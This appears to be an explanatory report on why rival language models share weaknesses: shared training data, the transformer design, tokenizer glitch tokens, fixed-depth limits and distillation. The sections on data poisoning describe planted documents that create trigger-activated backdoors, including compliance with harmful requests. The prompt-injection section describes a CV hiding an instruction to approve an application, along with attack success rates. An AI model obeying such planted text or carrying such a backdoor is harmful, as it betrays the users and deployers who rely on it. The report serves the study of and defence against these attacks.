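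*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a method that researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla developed to grade the summaries. On AI Accountability Lab's grading site, *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+, and the open Swiss model Apertus gets an A and an A+. The site lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that the lab thinks should have a summary but for which it found none.

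AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most developers for naming Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used, so outsiders can't look up which pages a model might have been trained on. Developers are also asked on the summary form to list the most relevant websites they crawled, but none had named any. Later that month, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

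In the summaries, OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026, while Anthropic dates its own from March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic must therefore get older versions of web pages from another source, and Common Crawl is an obvious candidate. Both companies say their crawlers don't bypass paywalls. Unless they license the missing text, their models probably lack many of the same newspaper and journal articles.

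Copyright cases have revealed more about books. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, was part of the Pile, and Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model lists it as training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, as well as millions of books from the pirate site Library Genesis. Meta downloaded books from Library Genesis too, according to the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month. The two rivals had the same collections, although these rulings don't establish which books went into their current models. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it read mentioned a data source then in litigation.

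OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which snapshots and websites they used, how many times they repeated each source, or exactly what their filters remove.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, shows how an error can travel from a page to several companies' models. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who checks papers for signs of fraud noticed the phrase in a paper about wastewater. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen papers used the term or a close variant, and that most of those first identified had authors from Iran.

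Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also hunts for fake papers, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article. In it, "vegetative" appears in the left-hand column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right-hand one, so software that reads straight across both columns would join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the digitising error to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

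The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may also have come from a translation error, as readers of the Retraction Watch article suggested in the comments. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the wrong term in English captions or abstracts, apparently for this reason. If both accounts of the phrase's origin are right, it arose twice independently, so sharing even a very unlikely error does not prove a common source.

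The phrase then probably reached the models through Common Crawl, which Snoswell and colleagues call the most likely route based on what they knew about each model's training data. They did not trace a particular page through a particular snapshot. According to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, the model's Common Crawl text came from 2016 to 2019, so it could have picked up the phrase from the old scans, the Iranian papers or both.

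A quality filter probably wouldn't remove the phrase, because the surrounding text is fluent scientific English and the usual filtering steps don't check whether a technical term is real. Human editors missed it too. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about one paper, a spokesperson said that the editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. A developer could delete every page containing the phrase, but that would also delete the articles explaining that it is a mistake.

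Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested which models had learned the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 could come from their training data, their size or both, so it is limited evidence of how the phrase reached the models. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 on Common Crawl, but GPT-2 was also less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and larger models memorise more of their training text. There is better evidence for some common source, because two companies' models are unlikely to have produced the phrase independently. Claude could still have learned it from the journal papers or from text that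 an OpenAI model wrote, without being trained on the original scan.

The test also gave the models an unusually strong cue, a passage from the original paper. Continuing that passage is close to reciting the paper, and a model that does this may never mention the phrase when a student asks how electron microscopes work. Newer models' training data probably includes the news coverage as well, so they may have learned the phrase mainly as a famous mistake.

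### Text that someone plants on purpose

The microscopy phrase got into the models by accident, but someone could also put text online in the hope that developers will train on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could cheaply alter some widely used datasets. They estimated that 60 dollars would have been enough to change 0.01 per cent of either of two large image datasets. They told the datasets' maintainers and recommended defences.

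Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

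The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but that didn't weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing open model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

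Because the researchers controlled the source, this is much more direct evidence than the microscopy case that training can pass a weakness from one source to several models. It also suggests that a company can't protect its model just by adding more text from elsewhere. If planted pages got into Common Crawl and enough of them passed two companies' filters, both companies' models might learn the same backdoor. Ordinary tests could miss it, since the models behave normally without the trigger.

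But the study's conditions were far from those of an attack on a frontier model. The planted documents went straight into the training data, so they did not have to get past a crawler or a filter. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the planted behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

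False facts may also be harder to plant than backdoors. A false date for a famous battle competes with every page that gives the right one, while a made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. The finding that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor may therefore not apply to ordinary misinformation.

### Learned in training or looked up

A chatbot can repeat a false claim that its model never learned. Many chatbots search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the prompt. The model uses that text in its answer, but its weights don't change.

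This distinction is central to the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the false story. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network was succeeding at "LLM grooming", flooding the web with text to influence AI models.

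Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They blame data voids, subjects that few reliable sites have covered. A search on such a subject may turn up little except propaganda.

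The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts treated the story as true or asked the chatbot to write it up as news, which makes repetition more likely. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues was small and used different questions, so its 5 per cent isn't a general rate either.

Neither percentage measures what the models learned in training. When an answer links to a Pravda site, the chatbot most likely found the page through a search. A better test would be to ask again with search turned off, preferably about a story that appeared before the model's training cutoff. If the model still repeats the story, it probably learned it during training.

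Several chatbots can make the same mistake because they learned it in pretraining or because their searches found the same few pages. For someone comparing their answers, the effect can be the same. But a search company can drop a bad site immediately, while a claim in the weights stays there until the developer retrains or edits the model.

### How errors drop out along the way

Even if two companies start with the same crawl, a particular error may not reach both models. Suppose each company independently keeps a tenth of the pages. If a false claim appears on one page, the chance that both companies keep that page is 1 per cent. If the claim appears on 50 different pages, the chance that both keep at least one copy is about 99 per cent. In practice, different companies' filters favour similar pages, so the chance that both keep a single page would be higher than 1 per cent.

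Filtering therefore makes models differ more in their rare errors than in their common ones, because popular misconceptions are likely to get through every company's filters. A model would also pick up these misconceptions from almost any large collection of human writing, so it is hard to attribute them to a particular shared dataset.

Deduplication can change which claim is more common. If a thousand pages give the wrong year for a battle because they all copied one article, deduplication may leave only one of them, while ten pages that give the right year in their own words would all remain. But deduplication won't remove a false claim that people have rewritten many times, as happened with the microscopy phrase across many papers.

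Licensed and private text could make models less alike if each company buys different material. OpenAI says its partnerships may give it access to archives that aren't public. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how much such material adds, and a publisher or data supplier could sell the same archive to both.

Later training can hide an error without removing it. A model might learn to give the right year when asked directly, yet still give the wrong one when continuing an old article. Direct questions would then not reveal the error, but the microscopy test, which asked models to continue a passage, might. With jailbreaks, too, sharing a data recipe did little to make models' failures more similar in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

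A cleaner test would compare ordinary models with models trained without the usual web text. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large, openly licensed dataset that could make this possible. It reports an overlap of less than 2 per cent of pages in a check of the 1,000 most common domains in FineWeb. If a model trained only on Common Corpus made the same mistakes as one trained on FineWeb, the shared pages would be an unlikely cause. The two models would have to match in size, design and later training, and the mistakes could still come from the many false beliefs that old books and government documents share with the web.

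## The shared transformer design

Two companies with no training text in common would probably still build the same kind of model, a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the design itself has weaknesses, every developer who adopts it inherits them, whatever training data they use.

### From tokens to a prediction

Each token in the model's vocabulary has an ID number. The model first looks up each ID in a table of embeddings, which holds one vector, a long list of adjustable numbers, per token. From then on it works with one vector for each position in the text.

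The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer does two things. Attention comes first and moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all of them vectors. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to i and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over all positions m up to i

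Here d is the number of entries in a key. The layer averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the vector at i. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can carry information about the trophy to the position of "it". Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A small neural network inside the layer, called a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

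After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

### How much the published designs differ

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares open models from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5 and notes how similar they still are to GPT-2, from 2019. Most of the changes he lists are refinements. One is rotary encoding, which newer models use to give attention information about word order that it would otherwise lack. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

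Designs differ more in how they save memory and computation. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the keys and values instead. Many models also replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a mixture of experts, a set of networks from which the model picks a few for each token. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) contrasts developers who use hundreds of small experts with those who use fewer, larger ones.

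| Model | Attention | Feed-forward part | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all six | Looks back over earlier tokens, with rotary encoding | Gated network at each position | |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Latent | Many small experts | 37 of 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Latent | Many small experts | 32 billion of 1 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Latent, restricted to selected tokens | Mixture of experts | 40 of 744 billion |
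| Qwen3 235B | Grouped-query | Mixture of experts | 22 of 235 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | Grouped-query | Fewer, larger experts | 5 of 117 billion |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Grouped-query | One network | All 24 billion |

Grouped-query attention and its close variants appear in 96 of the 138 designs that Raschka counts in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses attention methods that DeepSeek developed. These choices affect the cost of running a model much more than they affect its inputs and outputs.

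Some designs depart further from the original. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new token, instead of looking back at every earlier one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with some attention layers.

All of this concerns open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the design of their closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give a partial view of the company's methods, but GPT-6 Astra could differ from them in ways outsiders can't see. The open models and the published research make it reasonable to guess that closed frontier models are all transformers of roughly this kind.

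### Tokens that hide their spelling

Models that write good essays have often failed to count the letters in a word. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges the pair into a new token. The developer repeats this many thousands of times to build the vocabulary. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B turns the whole word "Infrastructure" into one token, so the model receives a single ID number instead of the letters. The model can learn the spelling only from other text that shows it, such as word lists or hyphenated forms.

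Byte-pair encoding can also create tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller sample of text, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*. If that sample contains a lot of spam and the developer later filters spam out of the training data, the spam phrases keep their tokens but the model gets little or no training on them. Researchers call tokens that cause strange behaviour glitch tokens.

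Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found some of these bad tokens in GPT-5. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, but according to its *gpt-oss* documentation, the open models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. Finke could therefore look for unusual embeddings in gpt-oss and try the same tokens on GPT-5. Both gpt-oss and GPT-5 failed to recognise many of the 50 Chinese tokens he tested, which included phrases from gambling and adult websites. Anthropic's Claude 4, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, always answered correctly. Since Finke chose the strings from OpenAI's vocabulary, Claude may still have bad tokens of its own.

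Models that share a tokenizer can still fail on different tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a 65 per cent overlap between the glitch tokens of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which used the same tokenizer, but only 34 per cent for the Llama 2 models, which also shared one.

The problem persists in recent open models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The share of tokens that failed at least one test ranged from 11.9 per cent (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.5 per cent (the older Mistral-7B). This definition of a glitch is broad, because it includes tokens that a model handles well except when counting their characters. Of these tokens, between 15 and 29 per cent failed only the counting test. Tang and colleagues also turned off step-by-step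 reasoning in the Qwen models, which might have done better if they had spelled words out first. There is no comparable count for closed frontier models.

Size and training matter even when the vocabulary stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and Llama-3.1-70B on 15,878 of the same 128,256.

Tang and colleagues then changed the tokens without changing the models' weights. For each glitch token, they searched for other tokens that spelled the same text, and used a lookup table to substitute them before the text reached the model. On average this repaired 85 per cent of the glitch tokens. In one example, a model interpreted "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a fort-building game until the repair split the token up. The models could evidently handle most of these strings when they were split into familiar tokens, so the problem came from the tokenizer and too little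 training on certain tokens.

The transformer design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness in spelling. A Mamba model with the same tokenizer receives the same ID numbers, so it has no more information about spelling than a transformer does. A transformer that read single bytes would receive every letter. Rival companies' models share the general weakness because their tokenizers all merge letters. They share a particular bad token only if they use the same vocabulary or if the same junk text influenced both vocabularies.

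### Instructions and untrusted text in one stream

Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow the hidden instruction. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only process.

A database can prevent the equivalent attack, SQL injection, because it can receive commands and data separately. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

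Developers mark where each speaker's text begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn in training what they mean. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models learn this. They put identical web text under different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from a model's internal vectors. When they labelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as the output of a tool, such as a web page, the classifier still gave the messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from the user. The models' internal vectors depended mostly on the style of the text and little on the label.

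This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 simulated attacks on an agent (a model that can take actions such as sending files), attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the planted command least similar to user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most similar.

One of the four models in the labelling test was NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, a hybrid that uses Mamba layers in place of much of a transformer's attention. Its results fell in the same range as the others'. This is evidence against the transformer design being the cause, although a hybrid still has some attention layers, so a pure state-space model would be a better test. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, don't solve the problem by themselves either, because they still receive the prompt as one sequence.

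Changing the input helps more directly. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transformer but gives every token two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data version is the ordinary embedding after a fixed rotation, which splits the embedding's entries into pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). From the first layer on, the same word therefore has a different representation in a command than in a CV.

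They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion weights this way on ordinary instruction data with no examples of attacks, along with standard versions that had only markers and a written explanation of which part was which. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate was 14.7 per cent for the standard versions and 4.9 per cent with the rotation. On another, the rates were 45.6 and 28.1 per cent. Part of the weakness therefore comes from an input format that developers could change without giving up the transformer. Some attacks still worked, which suggests that a clear label isn't enough and that the model must also learn to act on it.

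*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

Newer figures show a similar spread. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's previous Opus model was 5.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack succeeded against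 Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and a benchmark score can overstate how well a model resists attackers who keep adapting. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which human testers almost always succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Even so, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably both take their input as a single stream, so that format can't easily explain the tenfold gap between them. The format makes the attack possible, and training strongly affects how often it works.

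Opus 5 may still lose track of who is speaking. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) found that a message containing only "see the below" followed by a dash drew very strange replies, which he at first took for other users' prompts. If the message mentioned a story or a maths proof "below", the model wrote one. When asked why, it answered that the text had come from the user. Tang and colleagues list this among glitch tokens. Hruss thinks the model was continuing the user's unfinished message, as models do before post-training, and his explanation seems more likely.

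### A fixed amount of computation per token

A person given a row of five cups and a list of instructions for rearranging them would find the final order by applying the instructions one at a time. A transformer that must answer immediately can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers, however long the list is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can reproduce one forward pass, provided the model's numbers have a realistic precision. The gates include majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on and so make counting easy. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. TC⁰ is the class of problems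 that such circuits can solve.

The cup problem is probably outside that class. If each instruction is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, there are 60 possible final orders, and for long lists a fixed-depth circuit should do no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. This depends on a conjecture that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the bound because each token the model writes becomes input to another pass. A model that writes the order of the cups after every instruction has to apply only one rearrangement at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. With logarithmic growth, the model can do little more than it could without the steps, but with linear growth it can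 solve problems like the one with the cups.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers, using lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote out each step solved lists of every length. Erasing the steps before the model answered reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists and failed on long ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

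Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights also depended on their written steps. Erasing the steps lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition-style maths problems. Putting the sentences in a random order did not lower accuracy, but scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Nobody knows the best possible one-pass accuracy on these problems, so some of the loss may reflect how the models had learned to work rather than a limit of the design.

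The bound rarely limits current frontier models on hard problems, since they usually write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. It matters more when a developer turns reasoning off to save money, or when a task requires tracking many changes that the model doesn't write down. Even then, the theorem covers lists that grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a given model must fail on a list of 20 instructions.

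The limit also applies to some other architectures. Merrill and Sabharwal expected it to apply to any model that developers can train at massive scale, because such training needs parallel computation. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved a similar bound for Mamba and related models, even though these update a running summary token by token. The argument of He and colleagues covers any procedure with a fixed number of passes, which would include a diffusion model that always refines its text the same number of times. Older recurrent networks can avoid the bound because each step depends on the result of the one before, but this also makes them slow to train.

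Companies would probably run into this limit even if they had never copied each other's designs, because they all need to train on trillions of tokens in a reasonable time and the available hardware is most efficient at parallel computation.

### Swapping the transformer for another design

Beyond these three broad kinds of failure, the transformer may also make models alike in their ordinary strengths and errors. Researchers can test this by training a different design on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did so in *LLMs on the Line* with Llama-style transformers and Mamba models of about 420 million weights, and added larger public models to the comparison.

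At many points in training, they recorded each model's average loss, or prediction penalty, on general web text and its average loss on the correct answers to nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Both losses fall as training continues, and plotting one against the other traces out a curve. If Mamba did much worse on the tests than a transformer that predicted web text equally well, its points would lie on a different curve.

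The curves for the two designs almost coincided when the data and tokenizer were the same. Changing the tokenizer usually moved the curve a little, while changing the training data, for example from the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu to C4, moved it a lot. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. The pattern held across more than 6,000 saved copies of models, although one group of public models was an exception in the tokenizer comparison. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this was because those models also handled embeddings differently.

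Mamba and the transformer may have similar built-in tendencies, or enough data may override whatever tendencies they have. In either case, replacing the transformer would do little to change a model's overall profile. This also fits the suspicion that the "same architecture" effect on Hugging Face's leaderboard came mostly from inherited weights.

But the experiment compared average losses, and two models with the same average loss can still miss different questions. The matching curves therefore don't show that transformers and Mamba models make the same mistakes. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. A more direct test would be to train both designs on the same text and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. Training each design several times would show how much agreement varies by chance.

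On this evidence, the transformer design explains only a small part of the likeness between rival models. An untrained transformer contains no dates, opinions or tendency to give in to role-play, so the design can't explain why three models give the same wrong year for a battle. It helps explain why they all struggle with long chains of steps they don't write out, but models with other designs that train in parallel struggle with these too. Models have trouble identifying the letters in words and confuse instructions with other text because of how developers feed text into the network, which developers could change while keeping the transformer.

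## Distillation from a few leading models

Two rival models can also share mistakes because both learned from a third model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

### Matching probabilities or copying answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the technique its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible output. For a language model, the loss is:

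loss = − sum over positions t and tokens v of T(v, t) × log S(v, t)

T(v, t) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and S(v, t) is the student's. Unlike in pretraining, every token v contributes to the loss at each position, weighted by the teacher's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher model is completing a sentence with the year of a battle, and each year is a single token. It gives a probability of 70 per cent to 1643, the correct year, 25 per cent to 1642 and 5 per cent to 1644. A student that gives these years 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a loss of 0.87, and the lowest possible loss is 0.75. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, including the 25 per cent on the wrong year.

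The other form of distillation uses only the teacher's written answers. It is supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author of the examples:

loss = − sum over positions t of log S(yₜ, t)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. If the teacher picks tokens according to its probabilities, about a quarter of its answers will give 1642. A student trained on many of these answers learns roughly what it would have learned from the probabilities, but a single answer gives it only one year to learn from.

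A developer distilling another company's model usually has to train on its written answers. Paid services return text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary. Even with all the probabilities, a student model with a different tokenizer couldn't match them token by token. A developer distilling its own model has neither problem. Those distilling another company's model can also download a public dataset of answers that somebody else collected.

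A copy of a model's weights behaves exactly like the original, down to its glitch tokens and any backdoor. A distilled student keeps its own tokenizer and whatever it learned in pretraining, and it learns the teacher's behaviour only from the prompts that somebody chose to ask. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with Qwen and Llama models that it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These distilled models reason in R1's manner, but they are still Qwen and Llama models.

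### The accusations of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Detailed figures came a year later, when Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

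| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It said that the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The claims are specific, but the post contains no logs or account records that outsiders could check.

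The company also had something to gain, because it used the same post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that much of the online reaction was sceptical, and that commentators pointed out that authors had accused Anthropic of taking their books without permission. Anthropic had settled that case for 1.5 billion dollars. Even if it did copy the books without permission, its claims about the Chinese companies could still be true.

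The US government then made the same accusation. In an April memo seen by the Financial Times and quoted by PC Gamer, the White House described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander". On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which American models each firm had targeted.

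The agencies alleged that Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Caixin Global (2026) quotes them as calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". If the ministry is right, US models could also inherit weaknesses from Chinese ones, but the reported reply gives no figures or examples.

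OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the working that a model writes before its final answer and that OpenAI hides from users. It is valuable to a distiller because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to a single group. It didn't say how many requests succeeded.

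Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, objected to the alarm and urged the US government to let American firms use Chinese open models, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

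The best evidence that developers train on rivals' answers comes from the developers and researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for an investigation published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One of the papers, described in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024. Its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

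Mediafax summarises two more of the papers. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. In the other, from February 2026, university researchers and employees of the delivery company Meituan described a method in which GPT-4o helped prepare small models that coordinate coding agents. This evidence doesn't depend on an accuser's claims, but it concerns particular research projects and doesn't show what DeepSeek or Moonshot used to train the flagship models they sell.

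Reuters also reported that American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, and a Chinese government programme that supports its use in industry doesn't require the teacher models to be American.

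There is much less evidence for the reports about GPT-6 Astra. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody had published logs, account records or training data to support this, and that none of the three companies had confirmed it.

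### How much the students gain

The accusations contain three claims: that a company collected a rival's answers, that it trained on them, and that the training made much difference to its model. The accusers' logs can support the first, but the other two depend on what happened inside the accused company.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Allen Institute's open models, doubts the third. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), written in response to Anthropic's February post, he argued that the public evidence points to a small effect. The figures for DeepSeek fit his view. Its 150,000 alleged exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it prepared with its own R1, and some of them were grading tasks. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to dismiss, although a single coding session can involve many exchanges and nobody outside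 the company knows how many were used in training.

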